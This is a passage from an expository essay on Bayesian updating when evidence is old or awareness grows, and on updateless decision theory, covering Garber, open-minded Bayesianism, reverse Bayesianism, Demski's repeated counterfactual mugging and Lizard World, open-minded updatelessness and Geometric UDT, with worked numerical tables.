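For this answer to work, an agent must be able to doubt whether T implies E, which the usual axioms seem to forbid. Garber avoids this problem with a small language made for the purpose. In this language "T implies E" is a single sentence with no internal structure, and the axioms constrain only how such sentences combine through "and", "or" and "not". Garber gives the sentence some of its meaning by adding a rule that an agent certain of both T and "T implies E" must be certain of E. He proves that the agent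 can still be unsure of the implication.

In Garber's numerical example, the agent is certain of E and starts with these probabilities:

| | T implies E | T doesn't imply E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Learning that T implies E rules out the middle column. The probability of T rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In general, it rises if the agent thought T was more likely to imply E when T was true than when T was false. Here those probabilities were 75% and about 17%.

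Garber also considers a looser rule suggested by Good's work, under which an agent that proves something adjusts its probabilities until they are consistent with the proof. That rule doesn't help with Mercury because it requires P(E | T) to be 1, which it already was, so the agent has nothing to adjust.

Glymour thought Garber's answer was right in a sense but missed the most important question, which is what kind of connection between a theory and a fact makes the fact count as evidence. Colin Howson (2017) rejects the whole approach and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. Garber's table at least shows that learning a logical fact *can* raise an agent's confidence as it raised Einstein's. Whether confidence should rise, and how far, depends on the four numbers in the table.

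### Two ways to lack a theory

In the table, T has a probability of 0.4 before the agent knows what T implies. Garber says little about where such a number comes from, and assumes that an agent can add a new hypothesis at any time and extend its probabilities to cover it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, think this is the more basic problem, because an agent must have a theory before it can learn what the theory implies.

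Just before he did the calculation, Einstein had a theory but didn't know what it implied for Mercury, and more computing solved that problem. Le Verrier didn't have the theory, so he could have gone on forever computing the effects of Newton's law and of every possible hidden planet without arriving at curved space-time.

Two of the earlier examples differ in the same way. In the toy version of Solomonoff's prior, the third program was on the agent's list from the start and just hadn't finished running. But a program missing from a designer's finite list will never run, however long the computer keeps going.

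One way to avoid Le Verrier's problem is to list every hypothesis from the start. Demski remarks in the wiki entry *Problem of Old Evidence* that people doing Bayesian analyses typically pretend that all the hypotheses are already around. The universal prior does include every hypothesis that a program can express. Similarly, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* goes through a list of all efficient traders and adds one more to the market each day. A trader that can profit from a pattern the market has missed eventually enters and starts to correct the prices.

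A logical inductor can therefore start using a pattern that it had no way of using before. Conditioning on a short list of hypotheses doesn't allow this. But the inductor finds the pattern by exhaustive search. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so if a theory takes that many bits to describe, the search may have to go through an enormous number of useless strings first. Einstein found his theory in about eight years, and logical inductors don't explain how people invent theories while skipping nearly all of these strings.

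### Making room on the list

An agent that can't search everything may later consider a possibility that its earlier probabilities didn't cover. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. Conditioning can't handle this because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses the agent already has.

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that scientists keep a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the theories on their list is true. When someone proposes a new theory, scientists give it some of the catch-all's probability. This lets them follow Cromwell's rule without knowing what the new theories will be.

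Putting a number on the catch-all causes two problems. John Earman, another philosopher of science, worried that later theories would start with lower and lower probabilities. If the catch-all begins at 10% and each new theory gets half of what is left, the tenth theory starts at about 0.01%. The catch-all also makes no definite predictions, so the agent can't say how likely a shift of 43 arcseconds would be if the truth is something nobody has thought of. Without that likelihood, the agent can't work out how the evidence should change the catch-all's probability. Shimony himself suggested giving the catch-all no number.

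Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this suggestion into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. This would be surprising even in a kitchen that skipped the precautions, and the inspector now thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips were contaminated and would have turned positive on any dish.

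| | Safe kitchen | Unsafe kitchen | Contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Not considered |
| Chance of five positives | 1 in 10 billion | 0.032% | 100% |
| After the tests, with two hypotheses | 0.00003% | 99.99997% | Not considered |
| Starting probability, revised afterwards | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After the tests, with three hypotheses | 0.00000001% | 0.032% | 99.968% |

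The inspector gives the new hypothesis the probability it would have had at the start, then conditions on the old results. Although no new dish has arrived, contaminated strips are now over 3,000 times as probable as an unsafe kitchen, which had looked almost certain. Old evidence can therefore support a new theory.

The percentages in the table are all conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. The inspector gives the catch-all some positive probability but doesn't specify how much, so only the ratios between listed hypotheses have definite values. This also removes Earman's worry about the reserve running low, because the reserve has no specified size. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the inspector therefore never has an unconditional opinion about the kitchen. That may be a serious drawback for an inspector who must decide whether to close the restaurant.

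Assigning starting probabilities after the fact can favor hypotheses made to fit the data. Suppose a fair coin gives some sequence of ten heads and tails, and someone then proposes that the coin was bound to give exactly that sequence. With equal starting probabilities, the new hypothesis beats the fair coin by 1,024 to 1. The next toss may refute it, but someone can always propose another that fits every toss so far. An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth is guaranteed to converge on it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and offers a "forward-looking" version that keeps a form of it. A rule that ignored all data older than a theory would prevent the coin problem, but it would also stop Mercury's orbit from counting as evidence for general relativity.

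Philosophers also disagree about whether the catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that to define "everything else" an agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all and describes awareness growth as a growing ability to distinguish possibilities that one's beliefs already covered. An agent with Solomonoff's prior has an easy reply to Steele and Stefánsson, since for it "everything else" just means all the other programs, but people have no such list of possibilities.

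### Keeping the old ratios

In the inspector's table, the unsafe kitchen is about 3.2 million times as probable as the safe one after the tests, whether there are two hypotheses or three. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a general rule of this kind in *Reverse Bayesianism*, first circulated in 2010 and published in 2013. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, they hold, the ones it already took seriously should all give up probability in proportion. This is the reverse of conditioning, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

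Karni and Vierø build an agent's possibilities from the acts it could choose and the outcomes it knows about. A possible state of the world specifies an outcome for every act, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are nine. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have considered drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never heard of.

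They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that an agent's preferences between options that differ only in the old states shouldn't change, which is the third meaning of "fixed" from the first section. Suppose an agent thinks A is twice as likely as B, so it will accept losing a dollar if A happens in exchange for gaining more than two dollars if B happens. If a new possibility C then gets probability 2/5, A falls from 2/3 to 2/5 and B from 1/3 to 1/5. The probabilities and the set of possibilities they cover have changed, but the agent still accepts the same exchanges between A and B because A is still twice as likely.

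The rule doesn't determine how much C should get. An agent could follow it perfectly and give general relativity a probability of either one in a billion or 90%.

### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios often ought to change, and one of their examples also comes from Einstein's work. Nineteenth-century physicists could compare the claim that everyone measures the same speed of light, however fast they are moving, with the claim that the measured speed depends on their motion. When physicists learned of Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, they became more confident in the first claim relative to the second.

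In their everyday example, someone sees their partner, who had promised to work late, going into their best friend's house. An affair seems much more likely than an innocent friendship. Then another friend points out that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party, and the affair becomes less likely relative to the friendship. In a third example, a person wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy realises that the difficulty of the film's language also matters. The person thinks the owner prefers simple language and that thrillers tend to have it, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy, even though the new idea only divides up the old possibilities.

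A defender could say that each case has two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then it learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, because nothing would prompt the learning in the second step. That is a fair criticism of the surprise party, where the ratios change as soon as the agent becomes aware of the possibility. It is less convincing for Mercury, because Einstein had the theory before he derived the 43 arcseconds from it, and the second step was a calculation he could date.

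Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the ratio between two claims' probabilities should stay the same only when the new possibility isn't evidence for one over the other. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) uses two cases with the same structure to argue that even this restricted rule fails.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility deserves 20% in each case, the natural changes are:

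| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 50%, Bob 50% | Landlord 40%, Bob 40%, other tenant 20% |
| Coin | Heads 50%, lion 50% | Heads 50%, lion 30%, Stonehenge 20% |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. In the coin example, heads and tails should stay equally likely, so all of Stonehenge's probability should come from the lion. The restricted rule gives the right answer for the flat. But it also keeps heads and the lion equally likely, because both are incompatible with Stonehenge, and so it gives a fair coin a 40% chance of heads.

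The starting probabilities were the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers. Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered, and that what looks like a new hypothesis partly reflects those attitudes. A first-time visitor to the flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished, even if neither had ever thought about it.

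Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that in Mahtani's cases the agent must revise its view of what the possibilities are before any rule about ratios applies. Only then can it extend its probabilities to the new possibilities. With the coin, it would first have to settle that "tails" now covers both the lion and Stonehenge. This seems right, but it moves much of the difficulty into the first step, where the agent must use what it knows about coins and flats.

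A better argument could in principle settle which rule is correct, as betting arguments are meant to do for conditioning. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew (2022) examines whether the main arguments for conditioning extend to awareness growth. They all support conditioning on new evidence, but they support different rules for new possibilities.

### Never considered, or considered and ruled out

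In 1900 nobody had thought of general relativity, which is different from having considered it and given it probability zero. The probabilities may be the same in both cases because, as Wenmackers and Romeijn note, the standard Bayesian model in effect gives a missing hypothesis probability zero too. But when somebody mentions the hypothesis, an agent that had never considered it needs to form an opinion, while an agent that had ruled it out needs to change the opinion it already has.

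Conditioning can't help in either case. A catch-all can supply probability for a theory nobody had considered, but it covers only hypotheses that are *not* on the list, so it can't raise a listed hypothesis from zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe an intermediate case, in which the inspector may have known all along that strips are sometimes contaminated but left this out as too unlikely to consider. They suggest that the catch-all could hold such hypotheses with an infinitesimal probability, above zero but smaller than any positive real number. If the evidence becomes improbable enough under every listed hypothesis, the catch-all becomes a serious competitor again. The agent can then recover a hypothesis it had set aside, but not one it had given a probability of exactly zero.

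Karni and Vierø's rule does cover states with a probability of exactly zero. Their agent can imagine an act having a particular outcome while being sure that it never will. In one of their examples, physicists before Einstein could imagine light from a fast-moving torch travelling at the usual speed of light, but Newton's mechanics implied that it had to go faster. When they discovered that it doesn't, a state with probability zero gained a positive probability and the probabilities of the others shrank in proportion. If A has 60%, B has 40% and C rises from zero to 10%, then A falls to 54% and B to 36%. A later paper by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allows the discovery of a new outcome to reduce an old state's probability to zero.

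But Karni and Vierø take the discovery as given. Their rule specifies what happens to A and B once C has a positive probability, but not what would justify raising C's probability above zero. Steele and Stefánsson also leave open how an agent should respond when it learns that something it gave probability zero is true.

So leaving a hypothesis off the list excludes it less firmly than listing it with probability zero. If the agent follows a rule for awareness growth, it can give the missing hypothesis some weight as soon as it thinks of it, and old evidence may then raise that weight a great deal. A hypothesis listed at zero stays there until something persuades the agent that the zero was a mistake. *Open-minded updatelessness*, discussed in the next section, proposes letting an updateless agent's prior change as its awareness grows.

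## A bet repeated for ever and the case for revising the prior

An updateless agent pays Omega after losing the coin toss because its prior gave equal weight to a world in which it won. The agent never updates that prior, so its answer stays the same whatever it learns later. In August 2024 Demski used two thought experiments to argue that this is a flaw, and that an agent should sometimes revise the prior it acts on.

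### The same coin every week

Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns and asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using last week's toss. It will come back every week for ever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

In the second week, an updateless agent's prior still gives heads and tails one half each, so paying is still worth $4,950 a week. Demski assumes that every dollar matters equally and discounts later weeks to keep the totals finite. If each week counts 1% less than the one before, paying for ever costs the equivalent of $10,000 today on tails and brings in $1 million on heads, for an average gain of $495,000. Paying in only some weeks gains less, so the agent never stops paying.

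If Omega tossed a fresh coin each week, the agent could expect to be about $4.95 million richer in the actual world after 1,000 weeks. With a single toss that landed tails, the agent is $100,000 poorer by then and will keep losing money.

Demski expects most readers to feel foolish by about the hundredth payment. For those who don't, the example can use a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent then pays every week for the sake of a world it can prove impossible.

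Not everyone shares this intuition. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with paying for ever. One commenter would always pay when the bet was on the coin but leaned towards never paying when it was on the digit, because a universe with a different digit would contradict other things we know. Another pointed out that Omega could come once and ask for a standing weekly payment. That seems right, since the agent learns nothing relevant after the first visit and the repetition only makes the cost more vivid. Demski later admitted that the example mostly persuades people who already have the intuition, and relied more on the other thought experiment.

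### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives some probability to being born on Lizard World instead of Earth. The lizards value ordinary updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is to update. That policy includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. An updateless agent may therefore refuse to pay in order to get the lizards' reward, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

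Demski's version gives Lizard World a probability of 50%, but far less will do. With a probability of 1% and a reward of $1 million, the two policies are worth:

- refusing Omega: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- paying Omega: 0.99 × $4,950 = about $4,900

The agent refuses, and would do so at any prior probability above about 0.5%.

The lizards resemble the second predictor described earlier, who rewarded anyone who would have turned Omega down. Demski adds that a thought experiment usually supplies a prior that fits the story, with probability one half on each side of the coin and nothing else. A real agent has to learn what sort of problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior such as Solomonoff's, which includes many strange worlds. An updateless agent keeps giving weight to all of them, even after seeing evidence against them. Saying that such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging therefore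 assumes that no other worlds in its prior give it enough reason to refuse.

Dai asked why this should trouble updateless agents in particular. An ordinary Bayesian might start out fairly sure that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and would then go without apples for life. Dai suggested that in both cases a reasonable prior would give these beings very little weight.

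Demski replied that an agent that conditions on evidence has more ways to escape. Evidence can count against the apple god, and people can tell the agent that its expectations are off. Neither helps with the lizards, because an updateless agent uses only the weight it gave them at the start. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't clearly help either, because lizards who reward updating everywhere don't need a long description that singles out Earth. If there is a limit to how much their reward can matter, spreading it over many worlds means that little of it depends on what happens on Earth, but the lizards might reward only agents who refuse in every world.

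Another commenter argued that the strange worlds might cancel out. Suppose the prior also gives 0.6% to a world where other creatures pay $1 million for *not* updating. The advantage of refusing falls to $4,000, while paying Omega is still worth about $4,870, so the agent pays. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel so neatly. Dai is right that 1% is an absurdly high probability for the lizard world. But agents normally learn which of their starting probabilities were absurd from evidence, and an updateless agent can't use evidence to correct its prior.

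### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the result of conditioning P₀ on the agent's first n observations.

- **Learning-UDT.** (UDT is short for updateless decision theory.) For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are ones that an updateless agent with prior Pₙ would make.
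- **Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by P_f(t), where f(t) is a number of observations that keeps growing without limit.

Learning-UDT is stricter than it looks because n can be zero, so the agent's late decisions must be best under the original prior as well as every updated version of it. No agent can satisfy this in the repeated bet, where paying every week is best under P₀ but refusing is best under any version updated on the tails. An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior limits how far events in one possible world depend on what the agent does in another. Demski compares this limit to a standard assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no traps an explorer can't escape. Nobody thinks the real world is free of deadly traps, but without the assumption it may not be rational to explore at all.

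Eventual Learning instead changes how the agent decides. Suppose the agent makes one observation a week and f(t) is a tenth of t. If it sees the coin land tails in week 100, it starts using that observation in week 1,000, after 900 payments totalling $90,000. If Omega tosses a fresh coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because each toss is too recent to count. The lizards also stop affecting its decisions once its evidence that it lives on Earth is old enough.

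Nothing determines the right f, just as nothing determined the similar function that set how long the early stage of policy selection could compute. If f(t) equals t, the agent conditions on everything and refuses even the first time. If f grows very slowly, the agent serves lizards for a very long time. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what an updateless agent fails to do, and doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy it.

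Demski left open which broad priors, if any, would let a plain updateless agent learn in this sense. Diffractor has made some progress, but Soto says the results assume the environment contains little information that is harmful to learn. Demski suspects that such an assumption may hold automatically for limited agents, since they can believe in only so many links between possible worlds at once.

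Part of Demski's essay is a dialogue with an imaginary Bayesian critic, who argues that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its own world only when its prior gives it a good reason, and that both conditions amount to ignoring good reasons. The critic adds that reality doesn't forbid lizards, so a prior that assumes them away is a delusion. Demski grants that reality doesn't forbid them, but answers that a reason found in the prior isn't necessarily a good one. The prior in a thought experiment is right because the author says so, but nobody guarantees that a real agent's prior is right.

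The critic also warns that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved updateless agents to be any more stable, and suspected that one with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance. In 2025 Demski and colleagues proved some stability results, using the earlier assumption that only the agent's behaviour affects its payoff.

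A commenter had already questioned assumptions of this kind. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a thousand years later a superintelligence descended from that AI decides whether to take it. The person's choice is probably correlated with other people's choices, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. The person might not want the superintelligence to act on its own correlations. Demski agreed that ruling this out requires a big assumption, but thought that updateless decision theory would need a similar one anyway.

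### Why an agent prefers its own prior

The critic next argues that an agent must trust its prior, since by its own estimate no other set of probabilities would serve it better. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, makes this idea precise by asking how useful a probability is to someone who will have to act on it but doesn't yet know which decision they will face.

Suppose Alice thinks rain is 70% likely. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a random price between nothing and a dollar. If she buys whenever the price is below x dollars, her expected profit in dollars, by her own probability, is

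0.7x − x²/2

This comes to 24.5 cents if x is 0.7 and 22.5 cents if x is 0.5 or 0.9, so acting on any number other than her own looks like a mistake to her.

Philosophers measure the accuracy of probabilities with scoring rules, which impose a penalty that grows with the distance from the truth. A scoring rule is strictly proper if everyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to get the smallest penalty. Some natural-looking rules fail this test, including one that adds up the errors. If a red, a green and a blue ball are equally likely to be drawn from an urn, somebody who gives each colour one third is off by a total of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. Somebody who gives each colour zero is off by only 1, so they get the smaller penalty even though one of the balls must be drawn. Using a theorem by the statistician M. J. Schervish, Levinstein argues that an agent that values probabilities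 for the decisions they lead to will use a strictly proper rule.

This makes a dogmatic prior look good to the agent who holds it. If Alice gave rain a probability of zero, she would expect to lose half a cent by acting as if the probability were 10%. She would never see any benefit in giving rain some probability just in case.

Demski answers that the result covers only alternatives an agent can write out in full. Suppose Bob has read a perfectly reliable forecast. Alice doesn't know what it said, but she knows Bob is now certain of either rain or no rain. By her own probabilities, buying on Bob's judgment is worth 35 cents, and buying on her own is worth 24.5 cents. She can't yet switch to Bob's probability because she doesn't know what it is. People can likewise expect their later beliefs to be a better guide than their current ones without knowing what those beliefs will be.

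The critic objects that Alice can treat Bob's probability as evidence and adopt it when she hears it, which is ordinary conditioning and doesn't change her prior. Demski replies that Alice's beliefs must then already account for every way Bob's might turn out. She can't do this if Bob's mind is as big as hers, or if "Bob" is Alice herself after years of further thought.

Trusting Bob also doesn't help Alice correct a probability of zero. If her probability for rain is her expected value of Bob's, it can be zero only if she is certain that Bob's is zero too. So an agent that trusts its future self in this way expects its future self to rule out anything it has already ruled out.

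Demski imagines designers who know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI, but still have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in. If it contains too much knowledge, the AI will miss trades that people would endorse. The critic suggests using our own prior, but nobody can write that down. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is right. If the AI stayed updateless about this question, it might follow a policy that is catastrophic according to the correct one, so even the critic wants it to update here.

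Demski then applies the same reasoning to people. We are still finding out which prior we ought to use, so we shouldn't lock in our present guess either.

### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed a way to revise a prior without conditioning. They worry about agents that commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so the first driver to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins. Agents that can predict each other have a similar reason to commit before their rivals, and perhaps before considering everything that matters.

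A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan whatever new possibilities occur to it. Sometimes it can't, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the next move in the plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, judging by what it understands now. It then follows whichever policy is best under that revised prior and consistent with what it has already done. It still doesn't condition on what it has observed.

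In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first and knows her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare regardless, so she plans to dare. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible. She now considers that some predictors may be reckless and dare whatever she does.

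| Prior for a reckless predictor | Value of always daring | Value of swerving if the predictor dares |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |

Alice should change her plan if the reckless predictor deserved a probability of more than 10% at the start. If she gives equal weight to both kinds of predictor, she swerves, because the reckless kind now has a probability of one half, where her original prior gave it zero.

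The 5% row shows that Alice remains updateless. If her policy is always to dare, a normal predictor would have swerved, so she can infer that she is facing a reckless one and that daring means a crash. An agent that conditioned on this would swerve, but Alice still dares and crashes, because a policy of daring was worth more at the start.

Open-mindedness also lets other agents exploit Alice. If thinking of a reckless predictor would make her swerve, a normal predictor can foresee this and dare so that she thinks of one. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues define a second kind of agent that goes back to its old policy whenever revising it would allow this kind of exploitation. But that agent also crashes into every reckless predictor, and at a prior of 50% it loses 5 on average instead of 1. They show that no rule can always both prevent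 this exploitation and be best by the revised prior, and they choose the latter.

An open-minded agent may still want to become closed-minded. It might find that open-mindedness requires too much computation, fear that it will come to hold beliefs it now rejects, or expect other agents to respond better to a plan they can easily simulate. So the proposal doesn't guarantee reflective stability.

### Revising a zero after reflection

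Alice's case involves a possibility that nobody had thought of. The proposal also allows an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how priors should be set, though Macé and colleagues leave the details for later work. Through such reflection, the agent can revisit a hypothesis that it had considered and ruled out.

Suppose Alice has always known about reckless predictors but gives them a probability of exactly zero, because she follows the principle that no capable agent ever acts against its own interests. When a predictor dares, she cannot update by conditioning, because she would have to divide zero by zero. Later she thinks about where agents come from and decides that her principle was a bad one, because evolution might well produce some that would rather crash than back down. She concludes that a better principle would have given reckless predictors a probability of 20% from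 the start. Under that prior, always daring is worth −2, so she changes her plan to swerving.

Alice dropped the zero because she no longer accepted the rule that had produced it. She had not discovered a new possibility, and she could have gone through this reflection before the game began. The revision came from her views about priors, which her probabilities for predictors don't include, and not from her old prior, under which it would have been a loss.

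The proposal therefore depends entirely on those views, which it takes as given. It mentions familiar principles, such as treating possibilities equally or favouring simple ones. It also mentions the rule of keeping old ratios, discussed in the previous section, and the objections to that rule. Macé and colleagues doubt that any good principles for priors over logical facts remain to be discovered. A bad principle could just as easily lead an agent to give weight to something it had been right to exclude.

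An open-minded agent's prior is not fixed in any of the three senses. The agent replaces the prior's definition, which changes the numbers and usually the trade-offs. It still chooses as if from the starting point, before it had observed anything.

The term has since broadened. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Open-minded updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, Demski applies it to any approach that allows some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". That includes Eventual Learning, in which the agent's ordinary observations eventually change the prior it uses. One of the original authors pointed out in a comment on Demski's 2024 essay that their version allowed changes on only two grounds, new possibilities and reflection.

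### Which updates are safe

Soto accepts much of this but denies that it removes the trade-off between learning and avoiding exploitation. Soto also sees no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe and which are exploitable. Even learning which prior one endorses carries this risk, because another agent could punish it as easily as any other kind of learning.

Demski is willing to assume such punishments away to get clean results, provided the resulting theory still works tolerably well when they occur. In the repeated bet, an agent could pay for a while and then stop, and so get some of the gains without giving up too much in the losing world. Soto answers that the agent still has to choose each week whether to pay. Both points are true, and the two disagree mostly about what research to do. Demski hopes for a general theory with increasingly realistic assumptions, while Soto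 would rather study the particular priors and environments that people and AI systems are likely to have.

Responding to an essay by Soto, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that agents with different priors may still choose incompatible policies. Greater intelligence may not prevent this. It helps an agent beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining between superintelligences is more like playing the copy.

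A defender of the original proposal replied that an agent with a specific reason to think open-mindedness will hurt it can take that into account, and may stop being open-minded. Without such a reason, it seems arbitrary to assume that the harm outweighs the benefit. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect an agent from exploitation it hasn't thought of.

In Dai's view, working out what priors are and what they should contain is part of philosophy, and Demski's examples show little about learning as such. Demski agrees that the two problems are closely related, but they differ over what an agent should do until the philosophical problem is solved. If it were solved before anybody built an updateless agent, the agent's prior could stay fixed. Otherwise, the agent would need some way to benefit from later progress, which reflecting on principles provides.

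Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, would divide the prior in two, so that the agent keeps a fixed prior about physics but learns about logic. The agent should eventually do about as well as if it had known the relevant logical facts. Kosoy expects this to imply something like Eventual Learning but has not yet proved it. Her proposal is close to the middle position described earlier, in which the agent updates on computations but not on observations. It would handle the bet on a digit, which is the odder half of Demski's first example. It is less clear that it would handle Lizard World, which seems to be a hypothesis about the physical world.

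In the discussion under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai gives a reason for treating the two parts differently. Other outcomes of a coin toss may exist in other possible worlds, but it is unclear what would have to exist for updatelessness about logic to make sense. This is much like the reason given earlier for keeping control in the paperclip puzzle.

One participant proposes treating logical facts as a kind of experience. When Omega announces that a digit is even, the agent may be inside a simulation that makes it miscalculate, while in the real world the digit is odd and the agent's payment earns a reward. This doesn't require an impossible world to exist. But a reply quotes Soto on the familiar problem that Omega has no principled way to identify which parts of the agent's thinking compute the digit.

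Soto also questions the division between truths of logic and truths about the world. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no sharp line separates them. Even if all advanced agents drew the line in the same place, some might gain an advantage by staying updateless about logic while the others learned.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski suggests treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain, as Garrabrant and Diffractor had also suggested. A bargain has to give each hypothesis something, whereas an ordinary average lets a hypothesis with enough at stake determine the agent's behaviour everywhere.

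The 2024 essay shows the effect on the repeated bet with a small example in which the agent starts with $500 and Omega comes five times. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails, rather than their average. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems recommends the same when both sides get nothing if talks fail.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average | Product |
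|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An ordinary updateless agent pays all five times. The bargaining agent pays only twice, because each further payment takes a larger share of what is left after tails. Demski admits that the example is contrived. The tails side gets nothing in return for its money, so a real negotiator in its place would refuse to pay unless the payment were part of a larger deal.

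Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, develops the idea into a specific proposal, using the example of an AI that has to learn what people value. People value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

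In the simplest version, each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. But a hypothesis may also assign value to what happens in other worlds, and Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. For example, if people value puppies, they may also want there to be puppies in the world where people value rainbows. One world can contain a simulation of another, and anyone who cares about what happens in abstract mathematical structures already has nosy values, so the idea is less odd than it sounds.

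| Policy | Average value, own world only | Average value, both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, an updateless AI learns what people value and acts on it. With nosy neighbours, it always fills the universe with rainbows, even when people value puppies and it learns this within seconds.

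Demski's proposal treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses, with ordinary updating as the fallback if there is no agreement. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. Ordinary updating gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. With nosy neighbours, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the AI makes what people value.

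The AI could reach the same policy by maximizing an average with different weights. With about 53% on puppies and 47% on rainbows, no other policy has a higher average than making what people value. Demski calls these weights the fair prior and the original 50–50 the honest prior. The honest prior still describes what the AI believed at the start, but the AI makes trade-offs using the fair prior, which comes from a bargain among the hypotheses.

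One commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct. If both hypotheses give the two worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that the commenter is right if the 50–50 split describes a real preference for both things. But if it describes ignorance of what people truly value, there is some case for a policy that can never ignore the true values altogether, even if it does worse on average. The commenter doubted that this answered the objection, given how the hypotheses were defined.

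Demski also acknowledges a serious weakness. If two hypotheses rank the AI's options in exactly opposite orders, any change that is better under one is worse under the other, so no change improves on the fallback under both. A broad set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs. The AI may then do no better than ordinary updating, unless somebody decides which hypotheses to include.

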